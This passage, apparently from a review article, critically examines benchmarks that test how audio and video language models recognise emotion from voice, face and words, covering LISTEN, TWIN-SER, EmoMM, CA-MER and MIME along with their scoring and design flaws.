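The best models scored 22.7% on laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, about ten points below the 32.6% they would have got by always choosing the most common label. All five models beat their prediction-marginal baselines, but only by 6 to 11 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, did worst here because it answered "neutral" for most clips.

These results may understate what the models can do. The sample question for this condition asks what tone "the literal meaning of this statement" conveys, although the clip contains no statement. That wording comes from the questions written for transcripts. If other items in the condition also use those questions, "neutral" is a reasonable answer to them. The model answered "happiness" to the sample question and was marked wrong because the label was "excitement".

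The sounds come from IEMOCAP, whose annotators watched the video and had followed the conversation so far. A sigh that sounds sad in context may be impossible to interpret alone, even for a person. Chen and colleagues tested no human listeners on any of the four conditions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 15.7% to 22.7%.

### Specialised recognisers on the same collections

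Without human scores, programs trained to recognise emotion in speech give the next best estimate of how much the voice reveals. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two open audio language models on 35 collections of emotional speech, eight of which also supplied clips to LISTEN. It compared the results with published scores from specialised recognisers, each trained on the same collection.

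The table shows accuracy on three of the shared collections. "Transcribing first" means the prompt told the model to write out the words before choosing an emotion.

| Collection | Labels | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2-Audio, transcribing first | Audio Flamingo 3 | Specialised recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 6 | 65.3% | 23.9% | 57.5% | 76.5% |
| ESD | 5 | 38.2% | 25.7% | 37.7% | 84.6% |
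| IEMOCAP | 4 | 57.0% | 46.9% | 63.9% | 72.9% |

The 91 actors in CREMA-D read the same twelve sentences in different emotions, so the words don't reveal the emotion, and an accuracy of 76.5% must come almost entirely from the voice. LISTEN's best model scored 35% on its neutral recordings, which therefore probably contain far more usable emotion than the model detected.

Qwen2-Audio did fairly well on CREMA-D when asked directly, but scored 41 points lower when it had to transcribe first. The same kind of interference lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score on LISTEN, though on CREMA-D Qwen2-Audio produced the distracting text itself. Transcribing first improved Qwen2-Audio's macro F1 on six of seven collections of natural speech, where words do carry emotion.

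The specialists lead partly because they trained on other speakers from the same collection. The general models may have had an advantage too. Audio Flamingo 3's published training data includes IEMOCAP and MELD, and Qwen2-Audio's training data is undisclosed.

### Voices that contradict the words

*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents TWIN-SER, a benchmark in which a larger share of the test depends on the voice. It consists of 378 synthetic clips, each with a tone that contradicts its words. In one, a soldier says "Mom, Dad I love you" in a frightened voice before a suicide mission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the scenarios, a speech generator produced the clips, and twelve people discarded those whose intended emotion was unclear.

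*When Tone and Words Disagree* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) had already presented what appears to be the same set of clips under another name, with identical scores, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The table compares Qwen2.5-Omni with emotion2vec, a speech model specialised for emotion, and with DAS, the recogniser that Peng, Huang and their team built. LISTEN takes some of its neutral sentences from RAVDESS. Emo-Emilia and EmoDB contain no deliberate conflicts, and neither emotion2vec nor DAS was trained on them.

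| Test | Qwen2.5-Omni | emotion2vec | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 75.4% | 70.1% | 76.6% |
| TWIN-SER (conflict) | 34.7% | 31.5% | 59.4% |
| Emo-Emilia | 70.6% | 52.8% | 51.1% |
| EmoDB | 87.9% | 71.2% | 68.1% |

LISTEN takes Qwen2.5-Omni's fall from 75.4% on RAVDESS to 34.7% as evidence that the model follows the words. It also argues that the words help models on collections such as RAVDESS, but they can't help there because RAVDESS uses fixed neutral sentences. The 75.4% instead suggests that Qwen2.5-Omni can recognise emotion from the voice, unless it was trained on those recordings.

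Qwen2.5-Omni's score of 34.7% is low, but a model that relied on words alone would score close to zero, because the clips were designed so that the emotion of the words is never the correct answer. Always choosing "sad", the most common label, would score 21.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni therefore apparently used the voice, but often answered with the emotion of the words instead.

DAS did much better on conflicts, but its 59.4% on TWIN-SER is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried six settings for how much of each signal to keep, which scored between 55.2% and 59.4% on that test, and adopted the best one. DAS also scored about 20 points below Qwen2.5-Omni on both unfamiliar tests without conflicts. Specialists therefore do better on data like their training data or when their design suits the test, while the general model does better on new recordings.

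### Whether the finding still holds in 2026

Most of the models in LISTEN did more than transcribe, and the strongest newer models use the voice far more than those did. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks from six existing benchmarks. Thirty of the tasks concern a property of the whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion, age or gender.

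They measured the contribution of the voice in two ways:

1. They made a synthetic voice read the transcript, once as a woman and once as a man, and subtracted the model's accuracy on these readings from its accuracy on the original recording.
2. They gave the model the transcript alone, then the transcript with the recording, and calculated the gain.

The first comparison is also affected by differences between natural and synthetic speech, and the second depends on how well a model combines text with sound. A gain that appears in both is unlikely to come from either flaw. The table gives the results for the 30 tasks.

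| Model | Accuracy with the recording | Advantage over synthetic reading | Gain over transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 points | 23.8 points |
| Qwen3-Omni | 59.9% | 18.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 56.7% | 18.3 points | 14.9 points |
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Gemma-4 12B | 34.7% | −0.4 points | 5.2 points |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains are much larger than any in LISTEN's matching condition. However, these averages include many questions unrelated to emotion, and a transcript reveals even less about a speaker's gender or age than about their mood. The gains show that the model uses the sound, but they don't measure how well it recognises emotion.

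The weaker models seem to receive information about the voice but fail to use it. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal signals of Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni. The probes identified cues such as pitch and emotion more accurately than the models answered questions about them. Part of that gap arises because the probes are trained on the correct labels, which the models are never given. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) similarly found that emotional tone could still be read from the signal reaching the language model in every system it examined except Phi-4.

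Further training on pitch and stress closed part of the gap, raising Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the 30 tasks from 56.7% to 69.5%, mostly because the model gained more from hearing the recording. The training did not reliably make models better at emotion. On seven tasks about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, whose question formats were not in the training data, accuracy rose by 4.3 points for Qwen2.5-Omni but fell by 4.1 for Gemma-4.

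### Recognising a feeling and acting on it

A model may identify an emotion when asked about it but still follow the words when carrying out a task. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested this with 183 phone-call scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same but the sound changes which action is correct. For example, when a caller agrees to pay forty dollars, the agent should process the payment unless she is sobbing, in which case it should switch to a hardship review.

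The leading systems recognised the cues about as often as some 20 volunteers, with scores of 0.77 and 0.79 after a correction for guessing, but they did not match the volunteers on the cues that human listeners had validated. When the sound called for a protective action, the 28 systems overall carried out the routine request on 41% of calls, compared with 58% for a pipeline that only read a transcript.

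Mangla's main test measures whether hearing a call improves a system's actions more than it improves those of the transcript pipeline. Only 11 of the 23 eligible systems passed. Nearly all of the advantage came from scenarios whose instructions stated how to respond to the vocal cue. Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly on 40% of emotional calls, and on 83% when the prompt described the caller's voice and stated how to respond to it. Much of the remaining weakness therefore lies in deciding what a tone of voice implies, which LISTEN doesn't test.

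The recordings are a weakness of the study. A Google speech generator produced most of them, and a Gemini model approved 247 of the 309 clips that count towards the scores without any person rating them. That model had agreed with people on only a third of 61 clips. Both choices may favour Google's systems.

The synthetic voices in *Hear2Act* (2026) conveyed the intended state clearly enough that human annotators identified it 92% of the time. But according to Mangla, the open models in that benchmark made almost the same decisions with the audio as with the transcript alone.

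The type of emotion also mattered. When the four leading systems had recognised the caller's emotion, they followed the words on 6% of calls involving acute states such as panic or grief, and on 52% of those involving quieter states such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm.

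## EmoMM: when words, voice and face disagree

In one clip from EmoMM, a benchmark of sentiment in short videos, the speaker's words are affectionate and the voice is subdued, but reddened eyes and trembling lips show distress. The transcript alone suggests a positive label and the silent video a negative one. When text, voice and face point to different sentiments, the disagreement is called a modality conflict. LISTEN tested conflicts between words and voice, and *EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, Findings of the ACL, 2026) adds the face.

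Words, voice and face can conflict because somebody is hiding a feeling, but also because of mixed emotions or a personal style of expression, as Wang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*. EmoMM does not separate these cases.

### Four labels for every clip

EmoMM has 2,000 Chinese clips from CH-SIMS v2.0, an enlarged version of CH-SIMS, and 2,000 English clips from the opinion videos in MOSI. Each clip has separate labels for the text, the audio, the silent video and the full clip. All four labels use the same five classes: negative, weakly negative, neutral, weakly positive and positive.

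The Chinese collection already had separate labels for words, voice and face, but MOSI had only overall ones. Sun and colleagues therefore recruited five trained annotators, who labelled all the transcripts, then all the recordings, then all the silent videos. This order kept them from judging the three signals of one clip in a row. Each annotator voted −1, 0 or 1, and the average of the five votes determined the class.

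The clips fall into three subsets:

- **Aligned:** every signal has the same polarity (positive, neutral or negative) as the overall label.
- **Conflicting:** at least one signal has a different polarity.
- **Missing:** three copies of each clip, each without one of the three signals.

The second subset is broader than its name suggests, because a clip can count as a conflict when its words are only neutral. In one example, somebody asks "Hey, got a cigarette?" with a positive face and a weakly positive voice, and the overall label is positive. The published accuracies imply that about two thirds of the intact test clips are in conflict. Half of the Chinese clips are in conflict by design, so about five sixths of the English clips must be.

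A single vote can also decide which subset a clip falls into. A signal is neutral only if its five votes average exactly zero. If four annotators vote neutral and one votes positive, the average is 0.2 and the signal becomes weakly positive. Annotator agreement on the English clips was 0.54 (Fleiss' kappa). Sun and colleagues call this substantial, but it is moderate on the usual scale. Some of the conflicts are therefore probably labeling noise.

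### Dividing the credit among three signals

To measure how much each signal contributes to a model's accuracy, Sun and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. They test the model on every combination of signals and average the accuracy that a signal adds:

contribution(m) = sum over sets S containing m of w(S) × [acc(S) − acc(S without m)]

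w(S) = (|S| − 1)! × (3 − |S|)! / 3!

Here |S| is the number of signals in the set. The weight is 1/3 for the signal alone, 1/6 for each of the two pairs that include it, and 1/3 for all three together. These weights come from the six possible orders of adding three signals. Video, for example, comes first in two of the orders, last in two, second after text in one, and second after audio in one.

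Suppose a model has these invented accuracies:

| Signals given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 20% |
| Text | 44% |
| Audio | 38% |
| Video | 32% |
| Text and audio | 50% |
| Text and video | 46% |
| Audio and video | 42% |
| All three | 50% |

Video's contribution is

(1/3)(32 − 20) + (1/6)(46 − 44) + (1/6)(42 − 38) + (1/3)(50 − 50) = 5 points

The same calculation gives text 15 points and audio 10. The three add up to 30, the whole gain over guessing, so text accounts for 50% of it, audio 33% and video 17%.

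Video adds nothing once the model has the words and the sound, but it still gets 17% of the credit here because it is useful alone. The shares also depend on the accuracy assigned to the model when it has no input, which the published formula does not specify. Setting that figure to 0% instead of 20% would raise video's share to 23%.

### Video's share under conflict

On the aligned clips, the three signals contribute about equally. On the conflicting clips, video's share falls from 33.3% to 20.8%, which Sun and colleagues call video contribution collapse.

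EmoMM also measures which signal the model follows, using clips in which exactly one signal disagrees with the overall label. With only two signals present, the model got the polarity right on 80.6% of clips where the text matched the label and 57.8% of clips where the video did. With all three present, the figures were 85.7% and 70.6%. The figure for audio fell between those for text and video in both tests.

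In one clip without sound, for example, the words are "I won't give up", but the face and the overall label are negative. The unmodified model answered "positive". The model called the clip with the cigarette negative, which matches none of the three signals, so a preference for one signal can't explain that mistake.

Part of the drop in accuracy follows from how the subsets were made. In an aligned clip, all three signals indicate the correct answer, so a competent model should benefit from each. In a conflicting clip, at least one signal indicates a different answer, and a model that reads that signal correctly is marked wrong. Accuracy from silent video alone fell by 16.0 points from the aligned subset to the conflicting one, compared with 10.4 for text and 9.8 for audio. This larger fall for video would make sense if the face were most often the signal that disagreed with the others.

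The labels suggest it was, at least in English. Sun and colleagues score agreement by the average number of classes between labels, from 0 if they are always at opposite ends to 1 if they always match. The chance column below gives the agreement expected if the signal's labels were unrelated to the overall ones. It assumes the overall English labels are spread evenly over the five classes, which was the goal of the sampling.

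| Signal | Agreement with overall label, English | Expected by chance, English | Agreement with overall label, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Audio | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Video | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

For the English clips, the video label agrees with the overall label barely more often than chance would predict. This may be because people who watch a vlogger with the sound off see only a person talking. A model that read every face exactly as the annotators did would learn almost nothing about the overall label, so it would be right to discount the video.

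In the Chinese half, by contrast, chance agreement is about 0.6, so all three signals are informative, and text is the least informative. *Make Acoustic and Visual Cues Matter* introduced this collection to give voice and face a larger role. According to *Fine-Grained Visual Preprocessing and Dual-Stream Temporal Modeling for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a system using only video told positive from negative on 68.8% of the collection's weak-sentiment clips, against 62.5% for one using only text. Following the text first would be a mistake on such clips. But the published order of text, audio and video pools both languages, and splitting it by language would make it easy to tell bias from good judgement.

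The audio labels also partly reflect the text. In the original CH-SIMS, the audio labels were close to the overall labels, which Yu and colleagues attributed to the recordings including the words. EmoMM's annotators were told to concentrate on intonation, but they could still hear what the speaker said. The overall English labels came from other people, the online workers who rated MOSI, so some disagreements between a single signal's label and the overall label may be disagreements between two groups of raters.

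### Whether video has too many tokens

Sun and colleagues attribute the collapse to a stable preference for text and to the number of video tokens. Attention weights set how strongly each input token influences a model's answer. Video yields many more tokens than text or sound, and most show background or parts of the picture that don't change, so video receives very little attention per token. Signals with more attention per token were also more likely to determine the model's answer when they were right.

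The low average is weak evidence by itself, since dividing by a very large number of tokens almost guarantees it. The masking test is better evidence. It used software to find the person in each frame and masked everything else, which cut the video tokens to about as many as the audio had. Adding video to the text and audio lowered accuracy on the conflicting clips before masking but raised it afterward.

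That result supports the explanation, but masking removed both surplus tokens and any distracting content they held. Masking the same number of tokens at random would help separate the two effects.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues trained a small add-on network to detect conflicts and adjust the attention inside Qwen2.5-Omni, shifting it from one signal to another and towards the most informative video tokens. Accuracy on the conflicting clips rose from 46.5% to 51.3%. It was 48.1% without the shift between signals and 50.2% without the shift towards informative video tokens. Removing the second shift reduced the number of correctly classified clips by only about six, which also suggests that surplus tokens are not the main problem. The network learned which signal to favour from the benchmark's own labels, so part of its gain may come from patterns specific to these two collections.

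The results fit a rival explanation in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), which argues that models can understand the sound in a recording but fail to weigh it properly against conflicting text. Reducing the models' trust in text made them rely on it less, but improving their audio processing did not.

Models don't always favour text over images. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a sentence, an image and a sound that described three different things, and asked what the example was mainly about. Eight of the ten, including Qwen2.5-Omni, chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. An image takes up many more tokens than a short sentence, although it is less repetitive than a video. So a large number of visual tokens doesn't by itself make a model neglect them. The preference for text probably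 depends on the task, since recognising a bird in a photograph is much easier than judging a faint expression.

### Accuracy with and without conflict

The test set has about 265 aligned clips and 530 conflicting ones, plus three copies of each with a signal missing. Uniform guessing would score 20%. The published overall accuracy counts all four versions of each clip equally, and the column below for all intact clips is calculated from it.

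| Model | Aligned | Conflicting | All intact | One signal missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.9% | 56.2% | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| VITA-1.5 | 53.1% | 47.8% | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52.1% | 46.5% | 48.3% | 43.3% |
| Video-SALMONN 2 | 49.1% | 41.3% | 43.9% | 40.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 27.6% | 26.4% | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| Video-LLaMA2.1 | 23.9% | 25.8% | 25.2% | 21.6% |

Conflict between words, voice and face explains little of Gemini 3 Pro's weakness. The model was wrong on 40% of the clips whose signals all agree and 44% of those whose signals conflict. If the two groups are otherwise equally hard, conflict accounts for about one in twelve of its errors on the conflicting clips. That share is uncertain because the 3.6-point gap has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Qwen2.5-Omni's 5.6-point gap is also within the margin of error.

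The open models lost more when a signal was missing. Compared with their scores on all intact clips, Qwen2.5-Omni lost five points and VITA-1.5 nearly seven, while Gemini 3 Pro lost just over one. EmoMM only removes whole signals, whereas MIME, covered in the next section, also damages them.

Most of Gemini's errors on the aligned clips were probably small errors of strength, such as answering "weakly positive" for "positive". It also had to score each clip from −1 to +1, and its scores on the aligned clips were off by 0.19 on average. Even if all of that error came from the 40% of clips it got wrong, the average miss on those clips was less than 0.5, whereas confusing "positive" with "negative" would mean a miss of at least 1.2.

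The benchmark makes that distinction unnecessarily hard because its prompt asks for the intensity of the sentiment, while its Chinese labels record how many annotators agreed on its direction. A clip that all five annotators found mildly pleasant would get five votes of +1 and the label "positive". The overall English labels record intensity, because MOSI's raters used a scale from −3 to +3. Five ratings of +1 on that scale would produce "weakly positive". The correct answer for the same mild clip could therefore depend on its language, and the model isn't told this.

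### CA-MER and the pull of the voice

Models tested on an earlier benchmark, CA-MER, favoured audio. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 1,500 film and television clips in three equal subsets. Only the face conveys the true emotion in the video-aligned subset, only the voice does in the audio-aligned subset, and both do in the consistent subset. In one video-aligned clip, a man whose wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him speaks in a composed tone, but his face is sorrowful.

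| Model | Input | Video-aligned | Audio-aligned | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Audio, text | 29.4% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Chat-UniVi | Video, text | 43.4% | 42.3% | 50.4% |
| VITA-1.5 | All three | 49.4% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| Emotion-LLaMA | All three | 47.7% | 59.9% | 59.2% |

Emotion-LLaMA was 12 points less accurate and VITA-1.5 was 8 points less accurate when the face was the better guide. Han and colleagues conclude that emotion models rely too much on sound.

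The two benchmarks disagree less than their headline results suggest. CA-MER has no separate label for text, so it could not have detected a preference for text over audio. In both benchmarks, models favor the voice over the face. The words are also audible in the recordings and appear in the subtitles, so some of the apparent preference for the voice may be a preference for the words. Chat-UniVi, which received no sound, did about as well when the face was misleading as when it showed the true emotion. Either the subtitles made up for the misleading face, or the model read faces too poorly to be misled.

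The models also differ. Emotion-LLaMA represents a whole audio recording with one token and the video with 256, and Han and colleagues found that the audio token received far more attention than any video token. When they trained versions with more copies of the audio token, accuracy rose on the video-aligned clips and fell on the audio-aligned ones. With 256 copies, the bias reversed in favour of video. Like the masking test in EmoMM, this suggests that a signal spread over many tokens loses influence, though this test required retraining the models.

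*Layer Roles Matter* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, examined Emotion-LLaMA and two other emotion models on MOSI and MOSEI. Attention again concentrated on one dominant signal, such as audio. EmoMM took its English clips from MOSI, so their source can't fully explain the difference between the benchmarks.

The question asked may also matter, because CA-MER uses nine emotions, including doubt, worry and contempt, which tone of voice may convey better than words. Its labels are less independent than EmoMM's. GPT-4o labelled the pictures and the sound separately, and a version of Emotion-LLaMA labelled the combination. That combined label determined whether a clip counted as video-aligned or audio-aligned. Three annotators checked the labels, but Emotion-LLaMA was also one of the models tested. GPT-4o was prompted to avoid uncertain answers about the voice, so an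 ambiguous tone still received a definite emotion and could create a conflict.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, gave Qwen2.5-Omni, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and MiniCPM-o 2.6 the transcript and earlier dialogue of clips from MELD and IEMOCAP. They then added either the clip's own audio or video or material from an unrelated conversation. They did not use labels for individual signals.

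Adding the matching audio to the text raised accuracy in all six pairings of model and dataset, and the gain was statistically significant in four. Adding the matching video raised accuracy in only two. When the models had all three signals, replacing the audio lowered accuracy more than replacing the video in five of the six pairings. For Qwen2.5-Omni on MELD, unrelated audio lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and unrelated video by 0.5.

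The replacement audio also contained other words, so the test can't isolate tone of voice. But the audio clearly affects the models' answers. When Kim and colleagues replaced both sound and pictures, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on MELD was 3.7 points lower than with text alone. The size of the effect varied widely, and MiniCPM-o did slightly better on IEMOCAP with unrelated sound and pictures than with none. Baichuan-Omni and MiniCPM-o also scored below 48% on MELD in every condition, which is less than a program that always answers "neutral" would score.

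## MIME: when the face or the sound is damaged or missing

EmoMM deletes whole signals from its clips, creating what researchers call a missing modality. In everyday recordings a signal is more often damaged than absent, as when a cheap webcam blurs a face or somebody talks over the speaker. Researchers call this a degraded modality. MIME (Missing Information in Multimodal Emotion) tests both on about 2,000 short clips. Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Face Is Not All You Need* at the ACM Multimedia conference.

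### Four ways to spoil the input

A tester can remove the same signal from every clip, remove signals at random at a set rate, add noise, or damage part of a signal.

*Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested five trained sentiment networks with only the text damaged. For 30% of the test clips in MOSI and MOSEI, the network's internal representation of the text was either set to zero or had random noise added to it. Zeroing the text lowered F1 on MOSI by 9.4 to 12.2 points. Because the other 70% of the clips were intact, the loss on the damaged ones must have been about three times as large. MISA's overall F1 fell 11.5 points from 82.4, which implies an F1 of roughly 44 on the clips without text, about what guessing between positive and negative would achieve.

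They then retrained the networks with the text damaged in 30% of the training clips, half of it zeroed and half noisy. For one network, BBFN, the drop caused by noise shrank from 8.6 points to 0.2, but the drop caused by missing text shrank only from 10.6 to 7.3, since training can't restore missing words.

Such training also gives an advantage to any team that knows how the test will damage the clips. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MissMAC-Bench*, set two rules against this. Developers may not build assumptions about the missing signals into the training, and a single trained model must handle every condition. The fixed part of their protocol removes one or two chosen signals from every clip. The random part removes signals until it reaches a missing rate:

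missing rate = signals removed / (3 × number of clips)

A rate of 0.5 removes 1,500 of the 3,000 signals in 1,000 clips. Each clip has three signals and must keep at least one, so the rate can't exceed two thirds, and the highest setting, 0.7, is actually 0.67.

Lin and colleagues also use a version that removes each signal of a clip with a set probability. At a probability of 0.5, a clip would lose all three signals one time in eight. The protocol excludes that case and rescales the remaining probabilities, so a clip loses no signals with probability 1/7, one with probability 3/7 and two with probability 3/7. On average, clips lose 43% of their signals rather than 50%.

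Both random versions assume that all three signals are equally likely to fail, although a microphone may fail more often than a transcript. *MissBench* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) therefore also gives each signal its own failure rate, such as 40%, 50% and 60%. It adds an index of how evenly the signals contribute to a model's performance. The paper describes the index as running from 0 when one signal dominates to 1 when all contribute equally, but the printed formula does the reverse, giving 0 for three equal shares.

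Results under these protocols should be compared with those of a program that always gives the same answer. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition*, tested seven trained systems on MELD with every combination of signals. Their own system scored 68.3% from the text alone and 68.9% from all three signals. From video alone, two older systems scored exactly 48.12%, with a weighted F1 of 31.27. A program that always answers "neutral" would get the same scores, so these systems had learned nothing usable from the faces.

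In *Modality Disentangled Learning for Incomplete Multimodal Emotion Recognition*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 90% of the data within the signals of MOSI and MOSEI. In some settings, an earlier system's F1 rose as more data was removed, while its errors on the sentiment scale kept growing. The researchers suspect that the system had fallen back on predicting the most common labels.

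### MIME's seven conditions

MIME takes its clips from social media and from CAER, DFEW, MAFW and FERV39k, a large collection of silent clips. Seven emotions appear about equally often, so always giving the same answer would score about 14%. Jia and colleagues used software to track the main person in each clip and blurred only that person's face. A light blur removes small details such as a tightened lip, while a heavy blur leaves a patch of colour. In the condition with no picture, the frames are black.

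MIME tested seven models zero-shot. The table gives the accuracy of five of them in per cent. The clip counts are inferred from the published percentages.

| Condition | Clips | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Doubao-Seed-2.0 | Qwen3.5-plus | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 400 | 46.1 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 37.6 |
| Light blur | 158 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 44.9 | 24.7 | 20.9 | 37.8 |
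| Heavy blur | 241 | 49.4 | 48.1 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 39.5 |
| No picture | 400 | 44.3 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 44.8 |
| No sound | 400 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 46.0 | 31.8 | 21.8 | 38.0 |
| Light blur, no sound | 208 | 38.0 | 40.9 | 35.6 | 23.1 | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| Heavy blur, no sound | 192 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 44.3 | 35.9 | 43.6 |

Across all conditions, Gemini 3.1 Flash had the highest F1, at 46.6, followed by Doubao at 45.3, and GPT-5.4 nano had the lowest, at 26.2. Disgust was the hardest emotion for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, which did slightly worse on surprise. Gemini recognised 21% of the disgust clips and Qwen3.5-plus recognised 8%.

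Jia and colleagues conclude that even state-of-the-art models are at an early stage. The models they tested don't support so broad a claim, because three of the seven are OpenAI's mini or nano models and Flash is the lighter line of Gemini. They also didn't test people on the damaged clips, so it is unclear how much emotion a person could still recognise in them.

### A consistency score that counts correct answers

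Each model had to describe what it perceived, reason from that to an emotion, and name the emotion. Qwen3.5-plus, acting as the judge model, marks the reply on a scale from 0 to 10:

- **Perception** is the average mark for the descriptions of the face, body, scene and sound. A signal that is missing from the clip doesn't count.
- **Inference** is the average mark for the reasoning from those cues to an emotion, with deductions for invented cues.
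- **Consistency** is meant to check whether the reasoning matches the final label.

The combined index weights the three:

index = 0.4 × perception + 0.3 × inference + 0.3 × consistency

Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 6.54, 5.24 and 4.68, which gives 2.616 + 1.572 + 1.404 = 5.59, the published value.

The third score, called consistency, gives a reply 10 if its label is correct and 0 otherwise, so the average is accuracy multiplied by ten and doesn't measure consistency. GPT-5 nano's accuracies, for example, amount to 590 correct answers out of about 2,000, or 29.5%, and its consistency score is 2.95.

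Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026) give an example of the difference on the benchmark's project page. The clip shows a woman in a kitchen with her face blurred, and the reference label is "happy". GPT-5 mini described the scene, reasoned that her posture bordered on surprise, and answered "surprise". The answer follows from the reasoning, but the reply got 0 for consistency. It got 8.33 for perception and 6.67 for inference, and its index was 5.33. If the consistency score had measured whether the answer matched the reasoning, the reply would have got 10 and its index would have been 8.33, above the 7.97 that Qwen3.5-plus got for the same clip.

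Accuracy therefore makes up 30% of the index's weight, yet Jia and colleagues present the index's correlation with accuracy as a finding about the value of good reasoning. The perception score doesn't have this overlap, and it also correlates with accuracy, at 0.96 across the seven models. But better models may be better at both describing and answering, and a correlation across seven models can't show that careful descriptions cause correct answers.

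MIME also concludes that models perceive well but reason poorly, because every model scored higher for perception than for inference. Qwen3.5-plus, for example, scored 6.70 for perception and 5.32 for inference. But the judge had different instructions for each score, and nothing shows that a 6 is equally hard to earn on both.

Qwen3.5-plus is both the judge and one of the models tested. It gave itself the highest marks for perception and inference, and it leads Gemini on the combined index by 5.60 to 5.59, although Gemini was more accurate. In MME-Emotion, any bias of the judge towards its own replies looked modest, but here a very small bias would be enough to change which model ranks first.

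The kitchen clip also raises a doubt about the penalty for invented cues. According to the reference description, the woman's face is heavily blurred, yet Qwen3.5-plus reported an upward curve of the mouth and a gentle smile. It still scored 7.67 for inference, a point higher than GPT-5 mini. Three experts marked 173 samples and agreed well with the judge (Cohen's kappa 0.85), but Jia and colleagues don't report agreement separately for the replies that the judge model wrote itself.

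### Each condition holds different clips

GPT-5 nano got 23.8% of the intact clips right and 49.5% of the clips with no picture. Removing the picture can't by itself double a model's accuracy, so something else must have changed too.

The clips differ between conditions, and each seems to appear in only one. GPT-5 nano's 20.89% with light blur matches 33 correct out of 158, and its 19.23% with light blur and no sound matches 40 out of 208. The other models' percentages fit the same totals, allowing for a few unusable replies. The totals for the seven conditions add up to 1,999, about the size of the whole benchmark. The project page also lists a separate data folder for each condition, and the average clip lasts 3.3 seconds in the intact set but 2.4 seconds in the set with no picture. If the conditions were copies of the same clips, the averages would be equal.

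This design is unpaired, so each condition has its own items. A paired design uses the same items in every condition, as EmoMM does with its three damaged copies of each clip. An unpaired comparison can still be fair if clips are assigned to conditions at random, but MIME did not assign its clips at random. Jia and colleagues had a Qwen model list the emotional cues in a clip, leaving out the facial details that the blur had hidden. A language model then predicted the emotion from the list, and the team discarded the clip if the prediction was wrong. They did not apply this filter to the intact clips.

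The filter makes the damaged clips easier, and sometimes it removes more hard clips as the damage gets worse. Under heavy blur the list contains no facial cues, so the filter keeps only clips in which the voice, the body or the setting reveals the emotion. Under light blur, a clip can pass the filter because of its face. This would explain why, with the sound removed, all seven models scored 7 to 21 points higher under heavy blur than under light blur.

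The differences between conditions therefore don't measure the effect of the damage, and the apparent effect of sound depends on which two sets of clips one compares. Jia and colleagues argue that sound compensates for an unclear face because, under light blur, the F1 of Qwen3.5-27b fell from 46.8 with sound to 30.8 without it. But under heavy blur its F1 rose from 40.8 with sound to 44.4 without it, and on unblurred clips it was 40.6 in both cases.

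The claim that body language and setting make up for a hidden face has the same problem, because the filter selected clips for which that is true. Testing the same 285 clips in all seven conditions would have avoided both problems without requiring more model replies.

### What the GPT models heard

OpenAI's small GPT-5 models accept text and images but not audio. Even so, GPT-5 mini got 50.0% of the clips with black frames right, the best score of any model in that condition. The models must have received the speech in another form, probably as text, because black frames alone would have given them no information about the clips. Both printed replies to the kitchen clip mention subtitles, which may have been part of the picture or supplied separately. Neither the paper nor the project page explains how these models received the sound.

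That gap matters because only the three GPT models scored higher without the picture than on the intact clips, by 21 to 26 points. The other four scored 1.5 to 10 points lower. The filter should have made the clips easier for every model, so it can't fully explain the GPT models' gains. If those models got a transcript only when there was no picture, their scores on intact clips are scores for silent video. That would fit GPT-5 nano's results on intact and silent clips, which differ by only two points. Or they may have had the transcript both times, and the frames distracted them. Publishing the exact input for each model would settle the question.

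### Noisy clips in the MER challenges

MER (multimodal emotion recognition) is a yearly competition in which teams train systems on labelled clips from Chinese films and television. Two editions had a track for noisy clips. Like MIME, they tested clean and damaged input on different clips, but unlike MIME, they did not filter the clips by whether a model could still solve them.

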